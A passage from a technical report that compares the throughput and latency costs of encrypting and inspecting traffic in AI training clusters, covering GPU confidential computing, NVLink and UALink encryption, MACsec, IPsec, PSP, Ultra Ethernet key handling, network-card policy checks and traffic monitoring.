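Published bandwidth tests may not show this effect. With four GPUs, a ring sends 1.5 times as much data per GPU as in-network reduction does. If the unprotected all-reduce that Asad and Grunseid measured had benefited fully from in-network reduction, protection should have made it at least 50% slower. It was only 19% slower, so the unprotected run probably didn't use in-network reduction. A developer whose jobs depend on it should expect a larger loss.

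The same conflict applies to InfiniBand switches. With link encryption, they could still add up data, but anyone who controlled a switch could read or change the gradients.

A developer who accepts that risk also needs a way to check the switches. Yin and Wang found that customers using a B300 server can verify the state of their GPUs but not the software that configures the NVLink switches or the routes it sets.

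A different kind of encryption would let the switch add numbers without decrypting them. Suppose the three accelerators in the earlier ring example add the secret numbers 40, 70 and 500 to their values of 1, 10 and 100. The switch receives 41, 80 and 600 and returns 721. Each accelerator subtracts the total of the secret numbers, 610, and gets the correct sum of 111. To hide the values properly, the secret numbers have to be random and new for every exchange, and the addition has to wrap around within a fixed range. The method suits whole numbers, but gradients usually have fractional values that vary widely in size. It also doesn't detect tampering, so an attacker could add 5 to the total unnoticed.

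### Vendors' claims

NVIDIA advertises "nearly identical throughput" for Blackwell GPUs with confidential computing. According to a reply in the NVIDIA developer forum thread *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, NVLink connections have their own encryption circuits that work at or near line rate.

Independent tests support the claim for computation. Yin and Wang found that matrix multiplication on a B300 kept 99.8% of its speed. The claim of "near" line rate for the links is somewhat generous, because all-reduces and all-to-alls between B200 GPUs kept 84–87% of their bandwidth.

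NVIDIA's published benchmark covers only a trained model answering queries. In *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, a mixture-of-experts model on B300 GPUs lost 1.0% to 7.5% of its throughput compared with running unprotected. NVIDIA summarizes this as up to 98% of unprotected performance, but the model lost more than 2% in 12 of the 14 settings. NVIDIA also ran the unprotected tests without an option that can speed up exchanges between GPUs, so the loss could be greater against the fastest unprotected setup.

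These results do not apply to training. Training steps on Blackwell servers took 11–24% longer in Asad and Grunseid's tests and 27–42% longer in Verma and Drean's.

NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* promises near-unencrypted performance across a rack of 72 next-generation Vera Rubin GPUs. The independent tests covered at most eight GPUs of earlier generations, so they can't confirm or refute this. The percentage loss could even grow, because a fixed delay takes up a larger share of the runtime on faster hardware. Yin and Wang found this pattern between current products. With the same software and model, throughput fell by about 10% on the slower RTX Pro 6000 and 26% on the B300.

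Newer servers could also reduce the fixed overhead by supporting TDISP, an emerging standard that would let a GPU exchange data directly with a protected virtual machine instead of through a shared buffer. Asad and Grunseid expect TDISP to remove much of the overhead between processor and GPU, but the hardware and software they tested do not support it yet.

Other manufacturers plan to encrypt accelerator links too. UALink is an open standard for such links within a rack. Its designers first left security out, assuming other layers would handle it, and later added an encryption scheme called UALinkSec. Neustadter and van der Leest (2026), in *Securing UALink*, describe a circuit design for UALinkSec that their employer, Synopsys, sells to chip makers. The circuit uses AES-GCM, can replace keys during operation and supports up to 1,024 accelerators. Synopsys promises low delay and no loss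 of performance, but gives no measurements.

UALinkSec makes encryption mandatory but authentication optional. Leaving out the authentication tag saves bandwidth, especially on small messages. A 16-byte tag adds 12.5% to a 128-byte message but only 0.4% to a 4 kB one. Without the tag, however, an attacker can flip a bit of the decrypted data by flipping the same bit of the encrypted data, and the receiver can't detect it. The draft SL5 standard requires accelerators to detect such changes, so a developer using UALink would have to turn on authentication to meet it and accept whatever delay that adds.

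## What encryption costs between servers

Encrypting traffic between servers should be easier than encrypting it between accelerators, because the server network carries about a ninth as much data per second. Chip designers already sell encryption circuits for the fastest network ports. If those circuits work as advertised, a large data exchange should take about 1% longer. Many measured slowdowns are far greater, but those tests used general-purpose processors or a switch without encryption circuits.

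### Processor, network card or switch

A server's processor can encrypt data without special hardware, but this removes much of the benefit of RDMA. The network card can no longer copy data straight out of GPU memory, because the processor has to handle every byte first. *Efficient Algorithms for Encrypted All-gather Operation* reports that AES-GCM reached about 5.5 GB per second on a cluster with Intel Xeon processors and 100-gigabit InfiniBand, half of what the network could carry. If one processor core can encrypt or decrypt at that speed, an 800-gigabit port would need about 18 cores for outgoing data and another 18 for incoming data. Newer processors are faster, but each Rubin GPU has as much network bandwidth as two 800-gigabit ports.

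Encryption on the network card avoids this. The card encrypts each packet as it sends it, and the receiving card decrypts it before writing the data to memory, so the processor is not involved in the transfer. The data is still unencrypted between the GPU and the card. The encryption circuits take up chip area, use power, and add a small delay to every packet.

A switch can also encrypt, but how well it does so depends on whether it has circuits for it. Intel's programmable Tofino switch has none. *Securing High-Performance Data Transfers* describes a workaround that replaces AES arithmetic with table lookups. AES with a 128-bit key takes ten rounds, and each pass through the switch completes one round for one 16-byte block. A packet with 128 bytes of data, or eight blocks, must therefore go through the switch 80 times.

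| Data per packet | Highest speed with almost no packet loss |
|---|---|
| 16 bytes | 0.37 Gb/s |
| 32 bytes | 0.76 Gb/s |
| 64 bytes | 1.83 Gb/s |
| 128 bytes | 1.90 Gb/s |

The test machines had 40-gigabit network cards, and unencrypted RDMA between them reached 37.2 Gb/s. With 256 bytes per packet, the encrypting switch lost 18% of packets even at 0.03 Gb/s. A program for 384 bytes per packet did not compile.

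The researchers consider the design viable for production, which may be true for small amounts of sensitive data. It is unsuitable for training, where a full 4,096-byte packet would need 2,560 passes. The method also encrypts identical blocks identically, so an eavesdropper can recognize repeated data, and data travels unencrypted from the server to the switch. Intel has been phasing out Tofino since 2025. None of this is evidence against switches with dedicated encryption circuits in their ports, which work quite differently.

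### Four ways to encrypt the server network

MACsec, the link encryption described earlier, protects one cable at a time. If a packet crosses three switches on its way to another server, the devices along the route encrypt and decrypt it four times, once for each cable.

IPsec encrypts packets from one host to another, and each pair of hosts agrees on its own keys. Switches between them can read only the addresses. Network cards can do the encryption, but IPsec was designed for general internet traffic and doesn't distinguish one RDMA connection from another between the same two machines. Its keys may therefore protect packets sent by any user of the machine, as the forgery tests described earlier showed.

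PSP, which Google developed for its data centres, also encrypts from end to end but greatly reduces what the receiving card has to store. When two machines set up a connection, the receiving card computes a key from its secret master key and a connection number, and the sender gets a copy of the computed key. Each packet carries the connection number unencrypted, so the receiving card can recompute the key instead of storing it.

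Ultra Ethernet's version, the transport security sublayer, uses a key shared across a secure domain. An operator can set up the domain to match a single job. In the mode for distributed programs, cards combine this key with the sender's address to derive a key for each sender. Hoefler and colleagues write that a management service hands out the domain key and replaces it when the domain's membership changes.

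| Method | What it encrypts | Who holds the keys | Bytes added per packet |
|---|---|---|---|
| MACsec | Nearly the whole packet, on one cable | The devices at both ends of the cable | 24–32 |
| IPsec | Contents of the packet, host to host | The two hosts or their cards | About 32 |
| PSP | Contents of the packet, host to host | The receiving card, which computes them, and the sender | 40, including an extra UDP header |
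| Ultra Ethernet | Data and, if the operator chooses, parts of the transport headers | All cards in the secure domain | 28–32 |

*sRDMA* (Taranov, 2021) gives the figure for IPsec, and *Ultra Ethernet for Next-Generation AI and HPC Workloads* (Hoefler, 2025) gives the one for Ultra Ethernet. In all four methods, most of the added bytes are an authentication tag, usually 16 bytes long, and a packet counter that keeps any two packets from being encrypted the same way.

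The network's protocols limit which of the four methods a developer can use. All four require Ethernet or IP, so none protects native InfiniBand traffic. Ultra Ethernet's method works only with its own transport protocol. Semiconductor Engineering's *Network Security For AI/HPC* predicts that network cards that also support the older RDMA over Ethernet will need IPsec as well.

End-to-end encryption cannot protect congestion marks, because switches have to add them to packets when a link is congested. Ultra Ethernet therefore leaves the marks unauthenticated. Someone who controls a switch could add false marks and slow the job, although Hoefler and colleagues say the design handles these signals carefully to limit what an attacker can do with them. MACsec protects the marks on the cable, but it does not stop a manipulated switch from falsifying them.

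### What the added bytes cost

If encryption adds 32 bytes to each packet, that is 0.8% of a 4,096-byte payload but 12.5% of a 256-byte one. The added bytes take up a slightly smaller share of the link's capacity, because an RDMA packet over Ethernet already has at least 58 bytes of headers. With the minimum headers, a packet carrying 256 bytes of payload grows from 314 to 346 bytes, or by about 10%.

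Most training traffic consists of full packets. Even the 63 kB messages in the earlier example of an all-to-all among 1,024 accelerators each fill about 15 packets of 4,096 bytes. The bytes that encryption adds should therefore take less than 1% of the bandwidth. Running MACsec underneath IPsec would add up to 64 bytes per packet, or 1.6%. Semiconductor Engineering's *Securing Terabit Ethernet For AI* recommends using several methods together, since each covers a different part of the network.

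Waiting for the authentication tag may take longer than sending it. The tag comes at the end of the packet, so a device that checks a packet before forwarding it has to receive all of it first. At 400 gigabits per second, 4,096 bytes take 82 nanoseconds to arrive. With MACsec on a route over three switches, the switches and the receiving card might each wait that long, which adds 0.33 µs. That is almost a quarter of the 1.4 µs that Choi and colleagues found for each round between servers. With end-to-end encryption, only the receiving card has to wait. The difference between the two methods is smaller if the devices already store whole packets to check them for transmission errors.

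### Where a network card keeps its keys

If each pair of machines has its own key, every network card in an all-to-all has to store one key per partner. According to Taranov, IPsec needs 16 bytes for a key and 16 for each connection's packet count. The next table compares the total with the fast memory, about 2 MB, on the network card that Wang and colleagues tested. The second column accounts for pairs of machines that use several connections at once.

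| Cards in the group | Connections per pair | Key data on each card | Share of 2 MB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 1 | 2 kB | 0.1% |
| 1,024 | 1 | 33 kB | 1.6% |
| 1,024 | 16 | 524 kB | 26% |
| 10,000 | 16 | 5.1 MB | 256% |

These totals are a minimum, because longer keys, addresses and protection against repeated packets take additional space. But separate keys probably still fit in the card's memory for groups of 64, the size NVIDIA uses for DeepSeek-V3. Memory runs short when thousands of cards communicate directly or when each pair has many connections. The keys then displace other data, and the card has to fetch what it needs from the server's main memory, which delays the exchange.

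Xia, Jiang and Yue (2026), in *Stateless Encryption Profile for Enhanced Encapsulating Security Payload (EESP)*, describe key storage as a practical bottleneck for IPsec in AI clusters. They work at Huawei and China Mobile, and their text is an unfinished proposal to the body that sets internet standards. It would let IPsec compute its keys as PSP and Ultra Ethernet do:

data key = *f*(master secret, label, context, length)

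The function *f* always gives the same result for the same inputs, but nobody can work back from the result to the master secret. The context identifies the device or connection and the current period, and each packet carries the context or enough information to reconstruct it. A card can then store a few secrets and compute the other keys from them. The proposal contains no measurements of how long this takes per packet, but it allows cards to keep recently used keys, which would avoid most of the repeated work.

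The idea predates both Ultra Ethernet and this proposal. *sRDMA* (Taranov, Rothenberger and colleagues, 2020) gave each RDMA connection its own key and offered a mode that computes those keys from a single stored one. The method needs 10 bytes per connection for the packet count, which reduces the 524 kB in the table to about 164 kB. It adds 16 bytes to each packet instead of 32. sRDMA uses the 24-bit number already in each RDMA packet as the lowest part of a 64-bit count that both sides keep. The 24-bit number alone would repeat after about 80 ms on a fast card, according to Taranov, which would let an attacker replay old packets.

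The researchers tested sRDMA on Broadcom's Stingray PS225, a network card with eight ARM processor cores and some support for encryption. The sending card's cores protected each packet, and the receiving card's cores checked it before writing the data to memory. This setup was a prototype for a card that would do the same work in dedicated circuits. *Securing High-Performance Data Transfers* describes sRDMA as having high throughput and little delay but being too closely tied to particular hardware. Hoefler and colleagues name sRDMA among the designs that inspired Ultra Ethernet's encryption.

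### What a shared key gives up

The drawback of Ultra Ethernet's shared key is that an attacker who extracts it from one card can derive all the other keys. The attacker can then read any traffic they intercept in the domain and forge packets from any member. Xia and colleagues tell operators to work out in advance how much damage a leaked root key would do.

The attacker does have to get the key out of the card. An intruder who has taken over only the server can send and receive packets through the card, as the job's own software does, but shouldn't be able to read the key if the card protects it properly. Rambus' *Multi-channel Ultra Ethernet TSS Transform Engine (UET-TSS-IP-69)* describes an encryption circuit for network cards that stores the domain keys in memory on the chip itself. This is more secure than keeping them in the server's main memory, though it doesn't rule out an attack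 on the card's own software.

PSP saves memory on the receiving card without this weakness, because each receiver has its own master key. If an attacker steals one, traffic to the other receivers remains protected. But software has to deliver a key to the sender for every connection. The sending server can store these keys in its main memory and pass the right one to the card with each transfer. A job with 1,024 machines still has over a million keys if each pair uses one per direction, but they take up little of the cards' scarce memory. For a developer who fears an intruder inside the job, this seems a better compromise than one key for everyone.

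Senders that share a key must also coordinate, because AES-GCM encrypts packets that have the same key and count with the same stream of secret bits. If that stream is the number 6, and two senders XOR it with the values 1 and 2, they send 7 and 4. An eavesdropper can XOR 7 and 4 to get 3, which is the XOR of the original values, without knowing the secret stream. Ultra Ethernet prevents this by giving each sender a derived key or by ensuring that different senders' counts don't overlap.

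Keys also need replacing, because AES-GCM becomes less secure as one key encrypts more packets. Hoefler and colleagues put the limit between 2<sup>27</sup> and 2<sup>34.5</sup> packets, depending on the security assumptions. An 800-gigabit port sends about 24 million full packets of 4,096 bytes per second, so it would reach the lower limit in 5.5 seconds and the upper one in about 17 minutes. If 1,024 cards encrypted directly with the same domain key, they would together reach the lower limit in about 5 milliseconds, which is another reason to derive a key for each sender.

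Replacing keys so often need not interrupt the traffic. Ultra Ethernet cards can hold the old and new keys at once, and they can derive new ones automatically as the packet count rises. A connection has to close and reopen after two billion packets, which take at least 82 seconds to send at 800 gigabits per second. Reopening can require one extra round trip, or none if both cards have saved the last packet count. A pause of a few microseconds every minute or so would not matter, even to a job with thousands of cards, but an implementation that paused for longer could become one of the stragglers described earlier.

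### Which exchanges can forward encrypted data

A shared key can save encryption work in an all-gather, but mostly not in an all-reduce. In an all-gather on the earlier ring of three accelerators, A encrypts its piece once and sends it to B. B forwards the encrypted piece to C unchanged and decrypts a copy for itself, which works because C has the same key. If every pair had its own key, B would have to decrypt the piece and encrypt it again for C. An all-reduce starts with a reduce-scatter, in which B must decrypt the data whichever keys the group uses, because it has to add its own numbers before sending anything on.

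The difference is large in a bigger ring. Suppose 64 accelerators take part and each encryption or decryption takes 1 µs:

| Exchange | Encryptions per accelerator | Decryptions per accelerator | Delay added to the exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-gather, shared key | 1 | 63 | 2 µs |
| All-gather, one key per pair | 63 | 63 | 126 µs |
| Reduce-scatter, either kind of key | 63 | 63 | 126 µs |

The 2 µs are the time taken by the first encryption and the last decryption, because the accelerators can do the other decryptions while later pieces are still travelling. An all-reduce, which needs both a reduce-scatter and an all-gather, would take 128 µs longer with a shared key and 252 µs longer with separate keys. In sharded data parallelism, a shared key would speed up collecting parameters but not exchanging gradients.

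This saving is available only if the accelerators or the communication software do the encryption. When network cards do it, the receiving card decrypts each packet before writing it to memory, then encrypts the data again if the accelerator forwards it. Ultra Ethernet also authenticates the packet's address, so a card could not simply send the same encrypted packet to another address.

### Lessons from supercomputers

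Programs on supercomputers usually exchange data through a library called MPI, and researchers have tried adding encryption to it. *Performance Evaluation and Modeling of Cryptographic Libraries for MPI Communications* (2020) describes versions of the library for Ethernet and InfiniBand that encrypt with AES-GCM on the server's processor. The listed operations include all-to-all, all-gather and broadcast, but not all-reduce. The researchers left key distribution for later. When a program receives data in the background, their software decrypts it only once the program starts waiting for it, so decryption doesn't overlap with computation.

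*CryptMPI* (2020) spread the encryption over several processor threads to bring it closer to the speed of the network. Sadeghi Lahijani and colleagues instead reduced the amount of work. They ran 128 processes, 16 on each of eight servers. In the simple method, every process encrypts its own piece, an ordinary all-gather distributes the encrypted pieces, and every process decrypts the other 127. But the 16 processes on a server all decrypt the same data, so they can divide the work, share the results and leave traffic within the server unencrypted. Each process then decrypts only seven pieces.

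The next table compares both approaches with MPI's standard all-gather on the 100-gigabit network. The last column shows the fastest of the researchers' methods for each size.

| Data per process | Standard all-gather, no encryption | Simple encryption | Best encrypted method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 byte | 10.6 µs | 293% longer | 31% longer |
| 1 kB | 56.6 µs | 112% longer | 10% longer |
| 256 kB | 15.9 ms | 137% longer | 12% shorter |
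| 2 MB | 137 ms | 138% longer | 14% shorter |

Even with encryption, the new methods were faster than the standard all-gather without it, because they move data between servers more efficiently. A fairer comparison runs the same method with and without encryption. For 1 MB per process, encryption added between 0.7% and 13% to the running time, depending on the method.

The researchers repeated the test with 1,024 processes on 16 servers of a supercomputer with a 200-gigabit network. Simple encryption made the largest all-gathers take about 21% longer. The best encrypted methods took up to 80% less time than the standard all-gather for large pieces of data, but up to 16% more for some small ones.

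Processors did all the encryption in these tests, so the percentages don't apply to GPUs with encrypting network cards. Dividing the decryption among a server's GPUs could still be useful. With 64 GPUs on eight servers, each GPU would decrypt seven pieces instead of 63 and could pass the results to its neighbours over the accelerator links. NVIDIA's optimized all-to-all already routes data similarly. Dividing the work this way only helps a developer willing to leave the accelerator links unencrypted.

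### Does line-rate hardware end the trade-off?

Vendors say that encryption on network cards no longer has to slow anything down. Semiconductor Engineering's *Ultra Ethernet Security (UET‑TSS) Tailored For AI And HPC* presents two circuit designs from Rambus that handle Ultra Ethernet's encryption at up to 1.6 terabits per second, twice the port speed of NVIDIA's ConnectX-9. It is a specification for chip makers who want to build the circuits into a card, and it gives the maximum data rate but no measurements from a cluster.

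The evidence is better at lower speeds. *1RMA* (Singhvi, Akella and colleagues, 2020) describes a network card that Google used in its own data centres. The card encrypted at its full line rate of 100 gigabits per second and handled 100 million operations per second, and replacing its keys caused little disruption. So encryption at line rate has been practical for years, at least on a card designed for it. Current cards must encrypt at eight times that speed, which designers can achieve by adding more parallel circuits. Hoefler calls bandwidth "simply a matter of area/cost", while delay is much harder to reduce.

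A claim that a card runs at line rate therefore doesn't show how much delay the card adds to each operation. The card may also slow down when it handles many connections at once, which Wang and colleagues found can happen even without encryption. A test with one long transfer between two machines would reveal neither problem.

NVIDIA's test of DeepSeek-V3 on H100 GPUs allows a rough estimate of how much encryption between servers would slow training. One optimized dispatch among 64 GPUs took 4,626 µs. Suppose encryption on the network cards adds 0.8% more data and 10 µs of fixed delay. The dispatch then takes 47 µs longer, or 1%. If all-to-all traffic takes 35% of each training step and no computation hides it, the step becomes about 0.4% longer, which a developer would hardly notice.

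The outcome would be worse if the network cards fell as far short of their specifications as encrypted accelerator links did. Asad and Grunseid measured a 13% loss of all-to-all bandwidth on links whose encryption supposedly runs at or near line rate. The same loss on the server network would lengthen the dispatch by 15% and the step by about 5%. Network cards may well do better because their circuits handle a much lower data rate, but only a test of real collectives could confirm this.

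None of the measurements discussed here comes from a large training run with encrypting network cards. The tests with many machines used processors for encryption, the programmable switch connected only two servers, and Google's figures describe the card itself. A useful test would train the same models with encryption on and off, on at least several dozen servers with ports of 200 gigabits per second or more. At least one would need to be a mixture-of-experts model, because its all-to-all traffic uses many connections at once.

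Amazon's SageMaker service can encrypt the traffic between the machines of a training job if customers turn the feature on. Amazon warns in *Protect Communications Between ML Compute Instances in a Distributed Training Job* that this can increase training time, and therefore the price, especially for distributed deep learning. The effect depends on how much the machines communicate. Encryption doesn't slow down jobs on a single machine or most of SageMaker's simpler built-in algorithms.

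AWS gives no percentages and doesn't say whether network cards or processors do the encryption. The network settings it asks for are those of IPsec, so the warning may describe software encryption. In that case, it is weak evidence about clusters whose network cards can do the encryption. Still, a major cloud provider does not promise that encrypting training traffic will leave speed unaffected. The feature is a single setting, so a SageMaker customer can run a few hundred steps of a job with and without it and measure the difference before paying for the full run.

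## What policy checks in the path of the traffic cost

Encryption cannot restrain an intruder who controls one of the job's own machines, because that machine holds the keys. An inline policy check might, since it can refuse a transfer even between two members of the same job. The time it takes depends mainly on how much of each packet the device has to read and how much it has to remember:

| Check | Work for every packet | What the device stores |
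|---|---|---|
| Comparing a partition key or address | One table lookup | The permitted values |
| Wrapping packets in a virtual network | One lookup, then adding or removing a header | Which device serves which address |
| Following connections | Looking up an entry, comparing it with the packet and updating it | One entry per connection |
| Reading the contents | Processing every byte | The rules or a trained model, sometimes also earlier packets |

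### Checks that need only a header

A switch can use dedicated circuits to compare a packet's header field with its table. The comparison takes about the same time for every packet, and the circuits can accept the next packet before they finish the current one. Each packet therefore arrives slightly later, but the link carries as many packets per second as before.

*Closing the HPC-Cloud Convergence Gap* tests this kind of isolation on Slingshot, using software that assigns virtual networks to containers (isolated packages in which cloud programs run). Over ten runs, throughput between two endpoints stayed within 1% of the unmodified system, a difference the researchers attribute to normal variation. The switches probably compared network numbers in both cases, so the test mainly measured the effect of the added software.

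Wrapping packets, as VXLAN does, takes more work and is slow if the server's processor has to do it. *Benchmarking tunnel and encryption methodologies in cloud environments* (2022) found about 15 µs of added delay for ordinary internet traffic, and 25 µs when a software switch did the wrapping. Even 15 µs is more than ten times the 1.4 µs that Choi and colleagues found for a whole round between servers.

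A network card or switch can wrap packets much faster. In a presentation, Alibaba Cloud (2026) reports that VXLAN adds 50 bytes per packet and 1 µs of delay, and reduces throughput by 1%, in training on about 1,000 GPUs. The 1% is consistent with the added bytes, which are 1.2% of a 4,096-byte payload. It could refer to either network bandwidth or training speed, and a presentation slide is weaker evidence than a documented test. The extra microsecond could matter more than the lost bandwidth for small exchanges. If it recurred in every round of an all-reduce among 1,024 accelerators, it would add 2 ms in a ring but only 20 µs in a tree.

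*ScaleAcross* (Inam, Bhavsar and colleagues, 2026) ran collectives over VXLAN but did not measure how much the encapsulation slowed them. The experiment emulated two data centres in software, with a round trip of 22 ms and about 800 megabits per second between the sites. Two jobs trained a small language model at the same time, each on its own virtual network. Machines could reach only others on their own network, so the isolation worked. In the job that used all-reduce, four workers exchanged about 312 MB of gradients per batch, and a batch took between 5 and 11 seconds. There was no comparison run without VXLAN, and that variation in batch time would have hidden a slowdown of a few percent.

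Changing the rules can also cause delays. Lu, Gao and Feng (2025), who describe a network for AI training in the cloud, report that the rules on their network cards didn't fully separate RDMA from other traffic, so changes to the rules for other traffic often slowed RDMA as well. A test with a fixed set of rules would miss this problem, but a cloud operator changes rules whenever a customer starts or stops a machine.

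### Why a central firewall is too slow

Companies often send internal traffic through a firewall that tracks connections and inspects their contents. In a training cluster, 1,024 accelerators with 400 gigabits per second each can send about 410 terabits per second. Assuming one firewall can inspect 1 terabit per second, the operator would need about 410 firewalls to keep up. With only one, an exchange that normally takes one second would take almost seven minutes.

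Akamai, a security company that sells an alternative, argues that sending internal AI traffic through central inspection points would break performance. The arithmetic supports this for the exchanges inside a training job. The alternative is to split the work among the network cards or rack switches. Each card then handles only its own 400 gigabits per second, but that still means a full packet every 82 nanoseconds.

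### Remembering every connection

Some rules are impossible to enforce one packet at a time. RDMA splits a large write into packets, and only the first contains the memory address. A 1 MB write fills about 250 packets, so a device that restricts where a machine may write has to store its decision about the first packet and apply it to the rest.

Network cards already do some policy checks. *Noisy Neighbor* describes separate tables in NVIDIA's BlueField-3 card for translating memory addresses and for access permissions, plus a cache for the state of connections. More detailed rules would need more entries in the same scarce memory.

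The slowdown depends on the pattern of the exchange. In a ring, a card communicates with two neighbours, so their entries can stay in fast memory. In an all-to-all among 1,024 accelerators with 64 MB each, the card sends about 15 packets to one partner, then moves on and may not need that partner's entry again until the next exchange. If the card has to fetch each entry from the server's memory, which takes 1 µs, and sends nothing while it waits, the fetches add 1,023 µs to an exchange that would otherwise take about 1,280 µs, making it 80% longer. For a group of 64, they add 63 µs, or 5%. A card that fetched the next entry while still sending to the current partner would lose less time.

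### Checking only when a connection opens

MTRDMA, the software by Wang and colleagues, checks programs' requests to open connections or register memory, rather than individual packets. It compares each request with a quota and either forwards or refuses it. After that, data travels as it would without MTRDMA.

In tests on 100-gigabit network cards, the check raised the average time to open a connection from about 240 to 276 µs. Bandwidth stayed within 1% of the unprotected value for messages from 512 bytes to 8 MB, and the delay of single writes stayed within about 3%. In an all-to-all among 1,024 processes, each process opens 1,023 connections, so the check would add about 37 ms per process at the start of the job. A server running eight of these processes would open 8,184 connections, which should take about two seconds at the roughly 5,000 per second that Wang and colleagues measured.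 This set-up time is trivial in a run that lasts weeks, unless machines fail so often that the job keeps rebuilding its connections.

The quota is a bigger obstacle than the time. Wang and colleagues assume that all connections fit in the card's fast memory, which holds 50 to 100 per port on the card they tested. With one connection per partner, an all-to-all among 64 accelerators needs 63 connections per accelerator, and one among 1,024 needs 1,023, more than ten times the card's limit. A quota low enough to protect the fast memory would prevent the larger job from starting. Methods that relay data through fewer partners, such as NVIDIA's optimized all-to-all, would make such a quota more practical.

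A check at set-up also can't restrict what a program sends once the connection is open. An intruder who takes over a legitimate process can use its open connections.

### Reading the contents on the network card

Heer and colleagues tested encryption and content inspection on BALBOA, their programmable network card. It uses an FPGA, a chip whose circuits the user can reconfigure, and runs at 100 gigabits per second. The encryption circuit added a negligible delay of ten clock cycles. They give this as 25 nanoseconds, but ten cycles at the card's stated 250 MHz would take 40. The same encryption on a 16-core server processor reached only about 29 gigabits per second, even for very large transfers.

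The card inspects each incoming packet by sending a copy of its contents to a small neural network while its other circuits process the headers. The neural network takes 44 nanoseconds per 64-byte piece, less than the header processing takes, so inspection caused no measurable loss of speed. If the neural network classifies a packet as malicious, the card flags it and leaves the response to software on the server.

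The classifier that Heer and colleagues trained recognized 97.8% of packets that consisted entirely of executable programs, and 89.4% of cases where a program was hidden in a larger message. These rates are of limited use for training traffic, because the classifier learned to distinguish malware from ordinary text, tables and images, whereas a training job exchanges long arrays of numbers. An altered gradient is also an array of numbers, and stolen weights look exactly like weights that another accelerator has legitimately requested.

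False alarms would be a serious problem at this scale. At full speed, 1,024 ports of 400 gigabits per second send about 12 billion full packets per second. If inspection wrongly flagged one in a million, software would have to handle 12,000 flags per second. Blocking flagged packets would be worse, because RDMA resends a missing packet with the same contents. The neural network would presumably flag it again, and the collective would stall until the connection failed.

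Faster ports need more circuits. BALBOA's basic functions, plus encryption and inspection, take up about 12.6% of the FPGA's logic, so eight copies for an 800-gigabit port would fill the whole chip. A purpose-built chip could fit the same functions into much less space, but the manufacturer would have to fix most of the design in advance.

### Vendors' claims about data processing units

A data processing unit (DPU), such as NVIDIA's BlueField, is a network card with its own processors, so it can enforce rules without using the server's. In *Secure the AI Factory*, Huffaker (2026), who directs security product marketing at Akamai, says BlueField can enforce Akamai's segmentation rules "at line speed" without affecting GPUs or training. Huffaker gives no measurements.

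His main example is a machine that prepares training data and may contact only the data store and the training service. Such rules control traffic at the edge of a training job, where delays matter much less than between its accelerators. Akamai's *East-West Is the New North-South* promotes a similar product in which a DPU in each top-of-rack switch checks the traffic. The company concedes that internal traffic often bypasses deep inspection today because inspection hurts performance.

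"Line speed" may not apply to every kind of check. According to Heer and colleagues, access to cache and memory limits the programmable functions that BlueField-3 can run in the path of the traffic. A DPU might therefore compare addresses at full speed but slow down when it has to track thousands of connections or read packet contents. A buyer would have to test those functions separately.

None of the studies discussed here timed the same collective with and without a policy check. The tests of BALBOA, MTRDMA and Slingshot used transfers between individual machines, and ScaleAcross ran collectives only with VXLAN turned on. Alibaba's 1% figure is the only one from large-scale training, and it covers encapsulating packets, not tracking connections or inspecting packet contents.

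These checks also apply only to the server network. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), points for inspection and enforcement "simply don't exist in accelerator fabrics". A DPU never handles the data that GPUs exchange over NVLink.

### Why inspection and encryption can conflict

Without encryption, a switch can read both the headers and the contents of RDMA packets sent over Ethernet, and Avesani and colleagues say engineers can examine them with standard tools. Encryption takes much of this away, depending on where it starts and ends:

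| Where encryption runs | What a switch can read | What the receiving network card can read |
|---|---|---|
| On each cable (MACsec) | Everything, once it has decrypted the packet | Everything |
| From network card to network card | Addresses, packet sizes and timing, sometimes connection details | Everything, once it has decrypted the packet |
| From accelerator to accelerator | Headers, packet sizes and timing | Headers, packet sizes and timing |

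Security software on the server can't check RDMA traffic as it arrives, because RDMA bypasses it. The software could examine the memory afterwards, but by then an accelerator may already have used the data.

Encryption and inspection work together best on the network card, which can inspect outgoing data before encrypting it and incoming data after decrypting it. But this makes the card a valuable target for attackers, because it has both the keys and the readable data. Inspection on the card also fails under confidential computing, where encryption ends inside the accelerator and no network device can read the data. The accelerator would have to inspect the data itself, which would take time from training or require additional circuits.

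Header checks still work with most forms of encryption. A switch can block a machine from contacting one that isn't its partner, as long as the addresses remain readable and the encryption authenticates them. But a developer who encrypts traffic between accelerators can no longer inspect its contents on the network.

### Watching from outside the path

Operators can also monitor traffic without making packets wait. A switch or network card can send copies to a separate system, or just count how much each pair of machines exchanges. BALBOA includes a recorder that captures traffic in both directions at full speed and can leave out the contents. For 1,024 accelerators sending at full speed, the amount of monitoring data depends greatly on the level of detail:

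| What the operator records | Data per second |
|---|---|
| Complete copies of all packets | 51 TB |
| All headers, at 58 bytes per packet | 0.7 TB |
| One header in a thousand | 0.7 GB |
| One 16-byte total per pair of machines, once a second | 17 MB |

Copying all the traffic would require a second network as fast as the first. Traffic totals are easy to handle and would be enough to expose a machine that communicates with machines other than its expected partners. In the earlier layout with 16 expert groups, an accelerator has at most 78 partners, so any traffic to the other 945 accelerators would stand out.

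Traffic totals are less useful against an intruder who follows the job's normal pattern. An altered gradient has the same size and arrives at the same time as the original. In sharded data parallelism, each machine receives nearly all the weights anyway, so an intruder on one can save them without adding traffic. An intruder who needs data from elsewhere can collect it slowly. In a 100-billion-parameter job, each accelerator might receive about 600 GB per step for parameters and gradients. Copying another 200 GB in one step would increase that by a third, but spreading it over 1,000 steps would add 0.03% per step. Uneven routing in mixture-of-experts models would make this increase even harder to notice.

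Guo and Tomlinson warn that the size and speed of AI data centres make monitoring and real-time anomaly detection very hard. The Foundation for American Innovation says that techniques from ordinary company networks may not work at the data rates of AI training.

Monitoring adds no delay to the exchanges, but responding to an alarm can use up accelerator time. Pausing 1,024 accelerators for ten minutes to investigate takes about 171 accelerator hours. One such false alarm a day would take up 0.7% of training time, close to the throughput loss that Alibaba reports for VXLAN. An operator who lets the job continue during the investigation avoids this loss, but gives a real intruder more time.

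## How developers and cloud providers choose

Developers who rent accelerators leave part of the decision to the cloud provider. Amazon encrypts the traffic between its training servers by default, while Google does not make clear whether its default encryption covers RDMA traffic. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has published some details of its own choice, mostly about limiting what leaves its clusters.

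### What cloud customers get by default

Amazon's training servers exchange data through the Elastic Fabric Adapter, a network interface that bypasses the operating system much as RDMA does. According to AWS's *Data protection*, Amazon's Nitro network hardware automatically encrypts this traffic and detects changes to it, with "no impact to performance".

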